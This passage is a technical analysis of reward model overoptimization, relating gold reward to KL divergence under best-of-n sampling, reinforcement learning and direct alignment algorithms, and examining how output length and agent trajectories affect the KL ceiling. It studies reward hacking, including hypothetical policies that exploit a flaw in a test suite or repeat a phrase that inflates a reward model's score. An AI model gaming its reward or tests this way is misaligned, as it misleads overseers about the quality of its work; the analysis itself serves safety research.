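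A policy with low entropy per token can still be far from deterministic, because entropy adds up over a long output. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tracked five training settings and found that entropy generally fell while answers tended to grow longer, although on harder problems entropy sometimes fell only after a period of exploration. Suppose a model starts with 0.5 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and ends with 0.1 nats per token over 8,000. Its entropy per output has risen from 500 nats to 800, even though its entropy per token has fallen by 80%.

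## Do the predicted peaks and collapses lie within reach?

Several experiments have passed a peak in gold reward. With best-of-n sampling, falling back to the reference policy's gold reward would usually take more samples than anyone could feasibly draw. With reinforcement learning, whether gold reward falls that far depends on the policy the run ends with. If the fitted curve peaks at 50 nats, a policy that settles on one ordinary 200-token answer keeps about four fifths of the peak gain. Settling on a very unlikely string instead would take the policy far past the point where the curve returns to the reference's level.

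### Three events on one curve

Each fitted curve predicts that gold reward peaks, returns to the reference's level, and then falls far below it. Observing the peak does not show that the later events will happen. The return comes at 4 times the peak KL for best-of-n sampling and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If "far below" means a loss as large as the best gain, gold reward reaches that point at 5.8 times the peak KL for best-of-n sampling and 12.9 times for reinforcement learning. These last two multiples are the squares of the positive solutions to u(2 − u) = −1 and u(1 − log u) = −1, respectively.

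The largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues reached about 10 nats. By the same ratios, a fitted curve returns to zero within that range only if it peaks by 2.5 nats (about 32 samples), and it falls far below zero only if it peaks by 1.7 nats (about 14 samples). Only a poor reward model would produce a peak that early.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point, whether plotted against n or KL. Under these conditions, a curve that has turned down won't recover, but it could level off anywhere below its peak.

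### Published peaks

Gao and colleagues show their peaks and coefficients only in charts, so the numbers below are bounds based on the range of each experiment rather than values read from a plot.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiments with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. They found overoptimization hard to observe in this range with clean labels, so they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to make it easier to observe. The average peak therefore lies below 8.4 nats with noisy labels, and probably near or above 8.4 nats with clean ones. A peak above 8.4 nats would put the break-even point above 34 nats, which would take about 10¹⁵ samples to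 reach.

The peak also depends on the individual reward model. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Optimizing against the one with the highest validation loss didn't cause overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did. When they scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the five, best-of-n sampling showed no decline up to 8.4 nats.

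Coste and colleagues' PPO runs did decline, and most of their charts stop at a KL of 150 because the trend is already visible by then. But they estimated KL with k2, half the squared log ratio, which is on a different scale from the true KL. If they applied k2 to whole outputs, a reported 150 means a root-mean-square log ratio of √300, so the true KL is at most about 17 nats. If they applied it to each token and summed the results, the true KL could be as high as √(256 × 300) = 277 nats for answers of up to 256 tokens.

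*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also plotted gold reward against KL under PPO and found that it rises and then falls. It used a different open model family, with 1.3 billion parameters for the policy and the proxy and 6.7 billion for the gold model.

In the most recent refit, from September 2026, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. They fitted the height of the peak rather than its position, and found that the height grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They took the peak to be the highest point in the tested range, so a curve still rising at 8,192 answers counts as peaking there.

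If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, their theory suggests that extra KL stops helping somewhere between roughly log √(2M) and log(1 + 2M) nats for M comparisons. This range is 3.5 to 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 6.7 to 13.3 for 300,000. Past this point, gold reward levels off rather than falling, because the proxy in their proof equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it harder never lowers gold reward on average. In this model, gold reward would fall only if the proxy overrated some outputs, as trained reward models do.

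| Experiment | KL reached | Peak KL | Break-even KL by formula | Longest output, in tokens | KL at a typical output of that length | KL ceiling, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, best-of-n | 10 | below 10 if the curve turns down | below 40 | 200 (assumed) | 170 | 2,200 |
| Gao and colleagues, PPO | chart only | chart only | 7.4 × peak | 200 (assumed) | 170 | 2,200 |
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n, noisy labels | 8.4 | below 8.4 | below 34 | 256 | 220 | 2,800 |
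| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n, clean labels | 8.4 | probably near or above 8.4 | probably near or above 34 | 256 | 220 | 2,800 |
| Coste and colleagues, PPO | mostly below 150, by k2 | below 150, by k2 | unclear | 256 | 220 | 2,800 |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | chart only | chart only | unclear | 512 | 440 | 5,500 |
| Aouad and colleagues, best-of-n | 8.0 | below 8.0 if the curve turns down | below 32 | 1,024 | 790 | 12,200 |

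All KL values are in nats. The last two columns are rough estimates based on vocabulary size and the entropies that Yang and colleagues measured on stories. For references trained on example answers, they use 0.85 nats per token and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens; the last row uses 0.77 nats per token and about 151,000 tokens. Most answers are shorter than the maximum, so their limits are lower.

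### Best-of-n sampling with a peak at 5 nats

A best-of-n curve with its peak at 5 nats predicts the following:

| Samples per prompt | KL in nats | Gold reward, as a multiple of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 1 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 1.3 × 10⁹ | 20 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10¹³ | 29 | −1 |

Coste and colleagues report that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. At that rate, reaching the break-even point would take 74,000 GPU-hours for one prompt and 74 million for all 1,000, or about 8,400 GPUs running for a year. The sampling in the last row would take almost 700 million GPU-hours for a single prompt.

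Prompts whose highest-scoring answer is short and common may never get there at any price, because their KL levels off first.

So for best-of-n sampling with a reasonable reward model, the peak is within reach and the return to the reference's level practically isn't.

### Reinforcement learning with a peak at 50 nats

A reinforcement learning curve that peaks at 50 nats returns to zero at about 370 nats and is far below zero by about 645. In the earlier illustration, a policy that always gives the same ordinary 200-token answer has a KL of 140 nats. Then d is √(140/50) = 1.67 times its value at the peak, and the predicted gold reward is 1.67 × (1 − log 1.67), or 81% of its peak, so the policy has overoptimized but is still much better than the reference.

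If it instead converges to a fixed string of 200 random tokens, where the KL divergence is about 3,800 nats, the same curve predicts a loss ten times as large as the best gain. The table shows the same calculation for other peaks.

| Peak KL in nats | α/β | Gold reward if the run ends at 140 nats, as a multiple of its peak | Gold reward if it ends at 3,800 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | −3.5 | −64 |
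| 10 | 2.15 | −1.2 | −38 |
| 19 | 2.47 | 0 | −23 |
| 50 | 2.96 | 0.81 | −10 |
| 100 | 3.30 | 0.98 | −5.0 |
| 200 | 3.65 | 0.99, still rising | −2.1 |

A run that ends at 140 nats finishes worse than the reference if gold reward peaks below 19 nats. If the peak lies between 19 and 140 nats, gold reward has started to fall by the end of the run but is still above the reference's. If the peak lies above 140 nats, the run ends before reaching it. The middle range corresponds to a change of only one in α/β, from 2.47 to 3.47, so a modest error in the fit can change the forecast from a run that ends before the peak to one that ends worse than the reference.

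The scale of the PPO results from Coste and colleagues therefore matters. If their reported 150 corresponds to at most 17 nats, their peaks are low enough for collapse onto an ordinary answer to pass the break-even point. If it is closer to 150 nats, their peaks may well be in the middle range.

Developers can also move the peak by retraining the reward model on fresh outputs. Gao and colleagues work out the effect for k rounds of training that each cover an equal share of the distance d. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The gold reward then becomes

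R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the peak moves to k times the original d, and therefore to k² times the original KL. With two rounds, a peak at 50 nats moves to 200 nats, and the break-even point moves from 370 to almost 1,500 nats. A run that settles at 140 nats would never reach its peak. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds, because the scaling law probably fails when each round covers a very short distance.

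### The same curve for direct alignment algorithms

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, three direct alignment algorithms that need no separate reward model, on summarizing Reddit posts. For each algorithm, it trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written summaries.

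The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The smallest model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Many runs with a loose constraint performed best after a quarter of the training data. The paper found a similar pattern with a second model family and data set.

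The fits are much weaker evidence about what happens after the peak. The reinforcement learning formula fit better than a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which has the shape of the best-of-n curve, did about as well. If both curves peak at 50 nats, the reinforcement learning formula still predicts 61% of the best gain at 200 nats, while the best-of-n formula predicts no gain. Because both forms fit the data about equally well, the data can't settle which forecast is right.

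The break-even ratio of 7.4 also doesn't carry over directly to win rates. As printed, the formula gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, but the reference policy presumably wins some comparisons. If it wins 30% and the best policy wins 60%, the curve falls back to 30% at 4.6 times the KL at the peak, before it reaches zero at 7.4 times.

### Is the deep collapse an artefact?

One view is that the peaks are real and the deep collapse is an artefact of extrapolating the curve. Best-of-n experiments stop long before the predicted collapse unless the reward model is very poor. In reinforcement learning, a policy that settles on an ordinary answer does not reach the break-even point if the peak is above about 19 nats.

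The overoptimized answers that Coste and colleagues print also look fairly ordinary. A policy trained with PPO against a single reward model is asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It names the right one, then says repeatedly that it is a major hub for a variety of airlines. The answer is bad, but its words are common and its sentences are grammatical. Language models usually assign high probability to repeated text, so the answer's surprisal may even be lower than that of a good answer of the same length.

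The opposing view is that nothing stops reinforcement learning from reaching much less likely outputs. The ceiling for 200 tokens is in the thousands of nats, far above a break-even point of 370. A reward model that favours odd wording would be enough to get there, without gibberish. An answer containing 80 tokens to which the reference gives a probability of 1% each has a surprisal of at least 368 nats. Some of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues went beyond 150 on their scale, although the uncertainty about k2 makes it hard to say how far that is.

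Direct alignment algorithms can move probability to unlikely outputs for a different reason. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, and two comparisons that rank A and B in opposite orders. DPO's loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between A and B and, in the limit, for a policy that always gives C, which appears in neither comparison. If the reference gives C with probability 0.01 and splits the rest evenly, the KL is 0.01 nats for the first policy and 4.6 for the second. In a small simulated task, all three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

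The first view seems right for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, the evidence is inconclusive. The printed examples suggest that policies often stay near ordinary text, but they come from short runs with small models. A more capable policy or a longer search might find stranger outputs that score higher.

### What to measure

To decide between these views, one would train without a KL penalty until the KL stops rising, and regularly measure the gold reward and the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the reference. The KL can't exceed this surprisal. If the surprisal stays near 140 nats while the fitted break-even point is at 370, the policy can't be at break-even, however narrow its outputs become. If it climbs past 370, the policy has moved to text that is unlikely under the reference. Estimating the KL then shows whether the policy has passed the break-even point,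 and the gold reward at that KL can be compared with the formula's prediction.

This measurement takes little compute compared with training, since it needs only one pass of the reference model over each sampled output. In the earlier illustration, surprisals of 200-token answers vary by about 14 nats, so 256 answers would be enough to estimate the average to within about one nat.

The closest existing experiment is a PPO run of 10,000 steps by Coste and colleagues, more than three times their usual length. Gold reward stayed close to its best for policies trained against several reward models. But they used a KL penalty of 0.01, which limits the KL to 100 nats for each unit of proxy reward gained, so the run doesn't show where an unconstrained policy would end up. With a single reward model, they had to raise the penalty to 0.2 to prevent overoptimization. This penalty limits the KL to 5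 nats per unit and made the final policy noticeably worse.

### Inside the ceiling but outside the fit

Even if a policy can reach 370 nats, the curve may mispredict its gold reward there. The curve's accuracy depends on whether the proxy and the gold reward still relate to each other as they did in the experiments. The ceiling can't establish this, because it depends only on the reference policy and the output length. A fit to runs below 100 nats also includes no information about outputs that first appear at 300 nats.

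Averaging KL over prompts creates another problem. Suppose half the prompts have short answers and their KL stops rising at 20 nats. For the average to reach 370, the other half must reach 720. The curve near its peak reflects changes on all the prompts, but its continuation would depend on only half of them. There is no reason to expect the same coefficients to describe both.

The formula also describes only the policies that a particular method produces, not every policy with a given KL. A policy that always outputs the fixed string of 200 random tokens has a KL of about 3,800 nats. If the peak is at 50 nats and the best gain is one standard deviation of gold reward, the formula predicts a score ten standard deviations below the reference's average. Running the gold model on the string once would give its actual score. Another string with the same surprisal could score differently, but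 the formula predicts the same score for both.

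## How does growing output length raise the limit?

The KL ceiling grows roughly in proportion to the permitted output length, so raising the limit from 200 to 20,000 tokens raises the ceiling about a hundredfold. The KL that a policy actually reaches can grow much more slowly, because reinforcement learning changes only a minority of tokens. It is unknown whether the peak KL also changes with length, and the forecast can shift from severe loss to a near-optimal result depending on whether it does.

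### From 200 to 20,000 tokens

The lower and upper bounds on the ceiling derived earlier, T · log V and T · log(1/p_min), are both proportional to the maximum length T. With the illustrative p_min of e⁻³⁰, increasing T from 200 to 20,000 tokens raises the upper bound from 6,000 to 600,000 nats.

Collapse onto one ordinary output needs much less KL. Estimating that amount for reasoning text requires the average entropy per token. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) measured this entropy for small models writing out their own solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a selection of 500 harder ones. One of the models, R1-Distill-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

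| Reference and problems | Entropy in nats per token | Typical 200-token output, in nats | Typical 20,000-token output, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base model, GSM8K | 0.09 | 18 | 1,800 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned, GSM8K | 0.26 | 52 | 5,200 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.45 | 90 | 9,000 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.56 | 112 | 11,200 |

The last column assumes that the average entropy stays the same over 20,000 tokens, which is doubtful. The base model's figure also depends on who wrote the text it is continuing. Its entropy was 0.49 nats per token, more than five times as high, on worked solutions it had not written. A trained policy may also produce text unlike the reference's own, so 1,800 nats could be far too low.

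The same step looks smaller on the d axis of the reward curves. For R1-Distill-1.5B on MATH-500, the typical output moves from d = 9.5 to d = 95, a factor of ten.

### Longer answers in training

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known early case of length growth. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the model's average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens partway through. At a constant 0.05 nats per token, the growth in output length in *ProFit*, from about 1,400 to over 8,000 tokens, would by itself raise the KL from about 70 to over 400 nats per output, and a chart of KL per token would not show the increase.

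Raising the maximum response length raises the KL ceiling immediately, but it changes the KL itself only through answers that use the extra room. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues extended the maximum for a 32-billion-parameter model from 20,000 to 29,000 tokens, which raised the ceiling by 45%. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 63.5 to 68.1. If 5% of answers had been cut off at 20,000 tokens and all of these now ran to 29,000, the average length would rise by 450 tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, that would add about 22 nats to the KL.

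Average output length can also fall while the limit stays the same. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) studied training in which a model reasons briefly before predicting parts of ordinary text. Response length and entropy both fell steadily, and the model ended up writing short, formulaic completions. *DLER* (2025) penalized length and got shorter, more accurate answers. Its 7-billion-parameter model had slightly more high-entropy tokens after training, whereas another model trained for brevity had fewer. Shorter answers don't imply a lower KL. If a policy goes from 8,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each to 3,000 tokens at 0.05, its KL rises from 80 to 150 nats.

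Longer answers add some KL of their own, because the policy has to avoid stopping where the reference would have stopped. Suppose the reference stops with probability 1/500 at every token, so its answers average 500 tokens, and training changes only this probability, lowering it to 1/5,000. The answers become ten times as long on average, and the KL is only 6.7 nats. In this simple model, making answers r times as long adds about r − 1 − log r nats.

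Real models tend to stop at particular points, such as after stating a result. If the reference would continue with "Wait" 10% of the time at such a point and the policy always does, this adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence. If both models then assign the same probabilities to each of the next 2,000 tokens, those tokens add nothing. So a policy's outputs can become much longer with little increase in KL, as long as the policy writes the kind of continuation the reference would have written.

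### Which tokens count for an agent

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, such as running programs or searching the web, and reads the results of each step before taking the next. Its trajectory contains both tokens the model wrote and tokens its tools returned. The probability of the trajectory is the product of the probabilities of all these tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

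Given the same history, a search engine returns the same results with the same probabilities whichever model sent the query. Its factors are therefore identical under the two policies and cancel in the ratio:

log( π(trajectory) / π₀(trajectory) ) = Σ log( π(token | history) / π₀(token | history) ), summed over the model's own tokens.

The KL is the log-probability ratio between the optimized and reference policies, averaged over the optimized policy's trajectories. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, writing 100 tokens for each and receiving 2,000 in return. The trajectory has 420,000 tokens, but only the 20,000 that the agent wrote count toward the KL. At 0.01 nats per token, the KL is 200 nats, whereas multiplying by the full trajectory length would wrongly give 4,200.

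The cancellation depends on leaving the tool text out of the calculation. Both networks can assign probabilities to the words of a web page, and these will usually differ even though neither network produced the page. Software that sums log ratios over the entire trajectory therefore adds terms that are not part of the KL. The cancellation also fails if the "tool" is another copy of the model in training, because the copy's words are then the policy's own output and count toward the KL.

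Tool text can still influence the KL indirectly, because it determines the situations in which the model writes. Yang and colleagues tested a single step by giving models a task, the state of the environment and a partial plan, followed by one feedback message. The model's next step had higher entropy when the message invalidated part of the plan or was random noise than when it reported that everything was going as expected. The effect was smaller in models with heavier post-training. An agent that keeps meeting surprises may therefore keep returning to points where many continuations are plausible and training has more room to change which one it chooses.

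A deterministic policy can still produce different trajectories, because its tools may return different results. Its KL is the total surprisal of its own tokens under the reference policy, averaged over those trajectories. The upper limit is still proportional to the number of tokens the agent may write. With a p_min of e⁻³⁰, the limit for an agent that may write a million tokens is 30 million nats.

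At such lengths, small numerical differences add up. The software that generates text during training and the software that updates the network often compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses a worst case of 10⁻⁴ nats per token in its examples. If the average discrepancy were that large, it would total 0.4 nats over 4,096 tokens and 100 nats over a million. Log ratios computed with the training software would then understate the KL of the policy that wrote the text by that total.

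### Does KL grow in proportion to length?

Multiplying the average KL per token by a new length assumes that next-token distributions change as much, on average, at the extra positions as at the old ones. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Sparse but Critical*. The Qwen Pilot Team sampled 32 responses per problem from each model trained with DAPO or SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe. They compared the model's next-token distributions with the base model's at every position and found that training had barely changed them at most positions.

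On average, the shifts were largest near the start of a response, smaller through the middle, and slightly larger again near the end. The team attributes the large early shifts to decisions about how to approach a problem, and the increase near the end to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Individual responses varied widely, with large shifts scattered throughout.

To test whether the few shifted positions matter, the team let one model write and switched to the other only where their distributions differed by more than a threshold. These are the results for the 2024 AIME problems, with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

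| Main model | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | 26% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 45% | below 8.5% |

Inserting a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to that of the SimpleRL model, and a similar number removed the gain. The inserted tokens were mostly already plausible under the other model. Where DAPO had shifted a distribution substantially, the trained model's most likely token had a probability below 1% under the base model in only about 5% of cases. At one nat each, the 280 tokens in the second row would total 280 nats.

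These numbers aren't enough to determine how KL grows with length. The paper measures Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than KL, and it plots the shifts against relative position, which is the token's position divided by the response length. The early concentration could therefore cover a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of each response.

How fast KL grows with answer length depends on whether the large per-token shifts are confined to a fixed number of opening tokens or spread over a fixed fraction of the answer. Suppose the first 500 tokens contribute 0.02 nats each and all later ones 0.002. A 1,000-token answer then has a KL of 11 nats. Scaling in proportion to length would predict 220 nats for 20,000 tokens, but the true value is 49. The prediction of 220 would be correct if the large shifts always covered the first half of the answer.

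Other evidence suggests that at least part of the concentration is at fixed positions. In the base models that Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained without a penalty, the KL was largest at the first two tokens. Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls as an output grows, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. Later tokens are then more predictable, so fixing each to one choice adds less KL. As a result, the KL of a typical output at first grows less than in proportion to its length. The ceiling is not affected in this way, because it depends on the least likely tokens.

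Reasoning text is predictable only partly because it is long. Yang and colleagues found that Llama models trained on R1's reasoning had lower entropy than ordinary instruction-tuned ones at every output length, including the shortest. An average entropy measured on one kind of model may therefore be wrong for another, even if their outputs are equally long.

There is also a reason to expect growth closer to proportional to length. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the few tokens that carry most of the entropy are mainly words that mark a transition in the reasoning. Training seems to leave these decision points largely where they were. After Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps, the fifth of token positions where it was most uncertain still overlapped by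 87% with the base model's. If decision points occur at the same rate in longer answers, the opportunities for KL grow in proportion to length. KL may then follow the number of decisions more closely than the number of tokens. For example, an agent adds many tokens but few decisions when it copies out a long file, and many of both when it tries ten approaches to a problem.

KL can also grow faster than length if the policy loses coherence. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that, after training with a strong entropy bonus, wrote largely meaningless text with high entropy at nearly every token. The paper suggests that one uncertain token makes the next more uncertain, so a longer output has more chances to start a chain reaction. In the earlier illustration, fresh random tokens added about 7 nats each. At that rate, a breakdown halfway through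 a 20,000-token output could add tens of thousands of nats, although the reference's distribution also spreads out in such text, which would reduce the total.

### Does the peak move as well?

A direct test would refit the reward curve at several output lengths with the same models, data and reward. The overoptimization experiments described above had different length limits, but they also differed in almost every other way, so comparing their peaks can't isolate the effect of length.

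In theory, the peak could move in either direction. Suppose a long report consists of m independent sections, its gold reward is the average of their scores, and optimization changes all sections equally. If each section follows the reinforcement learning formula, its own d is the report's d divided by √m. Rescaling the gold reward of the whole report to a variance of one then gives

R = d(α − β log d + ½β log m).

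The extra term multiplies the peak KL by m, the number of sections. If a 200-token answer has a peak KL of 50 nats, a report of 100 such sections has a peak KL of 5,000 nats. The upper limit rises by the same factor, so the peak KL stays at the same fraction of the limit.

Now suppose that the decline comes from a single phrase that inflates the reward model's score wherever it appears. The reference writes it with a probability of one in a million at each token, so about one in 5,000 of its 200-token outputs contain it, compared with one in 50 of its 20,000-token outputs. A policy that always includes the phrase, but otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities, has a KL of 8.5 nats at 200 tokens and 3.9 at 20,000. The decline therefore occurs at a lower KL for longer outputs, even though the upper limit is a hundred times higher. If the phrase works only in the opening sentence,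 the KL needed doesn't depend on length.

Reward quality can also change with length. Kao and colleagues studied a reward equal to the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer after its own reasoning. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, the rewards for reasoning that ended in right and wrong answers moved closer together as the reasoning grew longer. A proxy that distinguishes right from wrong answers less well should produce an earlier peak. This is only weak evidence about the reward curves because they didn't use a separately trained reward model or plot gold reward against KL.

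A nat of KL also doesn't necessarily represent the same kind of change in long reasoning as in a short answer. Papamichalis and Ruane separated the next-token entropy that comes from choosing content from the entropy that comes from choosing whether to write a connective or formatting token, and which one. On the same worked solutions, the connective and formatting choices accounted for 14% of the entropy in GPT-2 and 40% in R1-Distill-1.5B. A policy could accumulate thousands of nats of KL from a fixed habit of writing "so" instead of "thus", with little effect on its answers. But connectives aren't always interchangeable. In R1-Distill-1.5B, knowing which one the model wrote gave 0.81 nats of information about the next word of content.

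A curve fitted on 200-token answers therefore can't safely be used to predict reward at the KL of a 20,000-token answer. For a policy that has collapsed onto a typical output at 9,000 nats, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a loss 21 times as large as the best gain if the peak is still at 50 nats. If the peak has moved to 5,000 nats, as in the report with 100 sections, the formula predicts that the policy keeps 95% of the best gain.

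## How little KL is enough for the best or the worst outcome?

If the reference policy solves a task with probability w, a policy needs only log(1/w) nats of KL to solve it every time, which is about 3 nats when w is 5%. Serious harm can take even less, since a policy that gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 outputs may have a KL below 0.1 nats. If the proxy reward has heavy-tailed errors, a policy can also raise the proxy reward enormously at a KL close to zero while gold reward stays the same.

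### Rejecting answers until one succeeds

To reach the minimum of log(1/w), a policy must keep the reference's successful answers in their original proportions. It can do this by drawing answers from the reference until one passes a check, a procedure that Beirami and colleagues analyse under the name rewind-and-repeat. Every passing answer becomes 1/w times as probable as under the reference, so the log ratio is log(1/w) for every answer the policy can give. The procedure takes 1/w draws on average.

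A policy that succeeds only a fraction p of the time needs less KL, at least p · log(p/w) + (1−p) · log((1−p)/(1−w)).

| Success rate of the reference | Average draws until success | Least KL to succeed always | Least KL to succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 13.8 | 12.1 |

Beirami and colleagues also prove that one can estimate log(1/w) without knowing the probability of any output. If the first success comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero if M is 1. For example, a success on the fourth draw gives 1.83 nats. The expected value of the estimate is exactly log(1/w).

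This calculation has to be done separately for each prompt and then averaged. If the reference solves half the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, the minimum is the average of 0.7 and 6.9 nats, or 3.8 nats. Using the overall success rate of 25% would give only 1.4 nats.

Best-of-n sampling wins more often than rewind-and-repeat at the same KL when the reward also ranks the successful answers. If answers never repeat or tie, best-of-54 sampling has a KL of 3 nats and beats a fresh reference answer 98.2% of the time. Rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that 5% of answers pass has the same KL and wins 97.5% of the time, but needs only 20 draws on average. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between win rate and KL, and rewind-and-repeat the better trade-off between win rate and compute.

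Any KL beyond the minimum is drift that isn't needed to get the reward. If a run ends with perfect accuracy at 100 nats on a task that needs only 3, a policy at 3 nats could have matched its accuracy.

The minimum also assumes that only good answers pass the check. Suppose 5% of the reference's programs pass a set of tests, and 0.01% of all its programs pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Rewind-and-repeat keeps these proportions, so one accepted program in 500 exploits the flaw. A policy that always exploits the flaw has a KL of at least 9.2 nats, only 6.2 nats more than the minimum for a policy that always passes without exploiting it.

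### The least KL for a graded reward

Most reward models give a score instead of a pass or a fail. For normally distributed rewards, the earlier bound of σ√(2K) means that gaining G standard deviations takes at least G²/2 nats. That is 0.5 nats for one standard deviation, 4.5 for three, and 12.5 for five. The best policy under a KL penalty attains this minimum. At 3 nats it gains 2.45 standard deviations, whereas rewind-and-repeat would select the top 5% of answers at the same KL and gain an average of 2.06.

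These figures assume that the policy optimizes the gold reward itself. A proxy learned from comparisons contains only limited information about the gold reward, and Aouad and colleagues derive a second limit from this. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and a given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. A policy with a KL of at most K, learning from M comparisons, can gain at most

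σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K follows from the fact that, for any function f of the outputs, the average of f under the policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference. If f is t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the reference mean, and rewards are normal, then the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

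The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the gold reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the highest of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

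Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The policy then draws about exp(K) of the relevant ones and keeps the highest-ranked. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. This also holds with noisy labels, if there are enough of them.

### Testing the limit on data

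In the experiments, the 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on these labels. With clean labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) fitted peak gold reward with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. When random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, R² fell to about 0.95 or 0.96.

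These high percentages are not enough to show that the square root of the logarithm is the right form. Each fit has ten points and two free coefficients, and for the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in log M reached 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for the square root of log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. The data do clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

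The comparisons also differed from those in the theoretical construction. Each training prompt had 600 answers in 300 separate pairs, so the labels never ranked a prompt's answers completely. The data set grew by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from covering more topics.

Aouad and colleagues used the pool of 600 answers per prompt only for training. Choosing from that pool at evaluation would have capped the policies' KL at log 600, or 6.4 nats. They evaluated on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, which raises the cap to 9.0 nats. At n = 8,192, each prompt has only one selected answer, so the last point on each curve averages 128 answers.

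They advise setting the KL budget near log(pM), because a smaller budget limits improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, this is 12.6 nats, which is beyond the tested range. The experiments also don't provide a value for p. If p were 0.001, the recommended budget would be 5.7 nats. For now, the rule is more useful for deciding how much to increase a budget as the data grows. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats.

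Whether gold reward fell after its peak matters for this advice, but the written results give only the peak's height. The theory predicts the plateau described earlier. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

### Rare disasters at low KL

The limit on gains also applies to losses, because Mroueh states it for the absolute change in average reward. If the gold reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, its average can fall at most σ√(2K) below its average under the reference policy. A loss of L standard deviations therefore requires a KL of at least L²/2 nats. At 3,800 nats, the bound allows a loss of 87 standard deviations, far more than the ten that the fitted curve predicted for a fixed string of random tokens. The bound is useful only at low KL, and it covers only the average reward.

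Suppose a policy behaves like the reference, except that a fraction α of the time it gives one particular output with surprisal S. Its KL is very nearly

α · (S − log(1/α)) + (1−α) · log(1−α).

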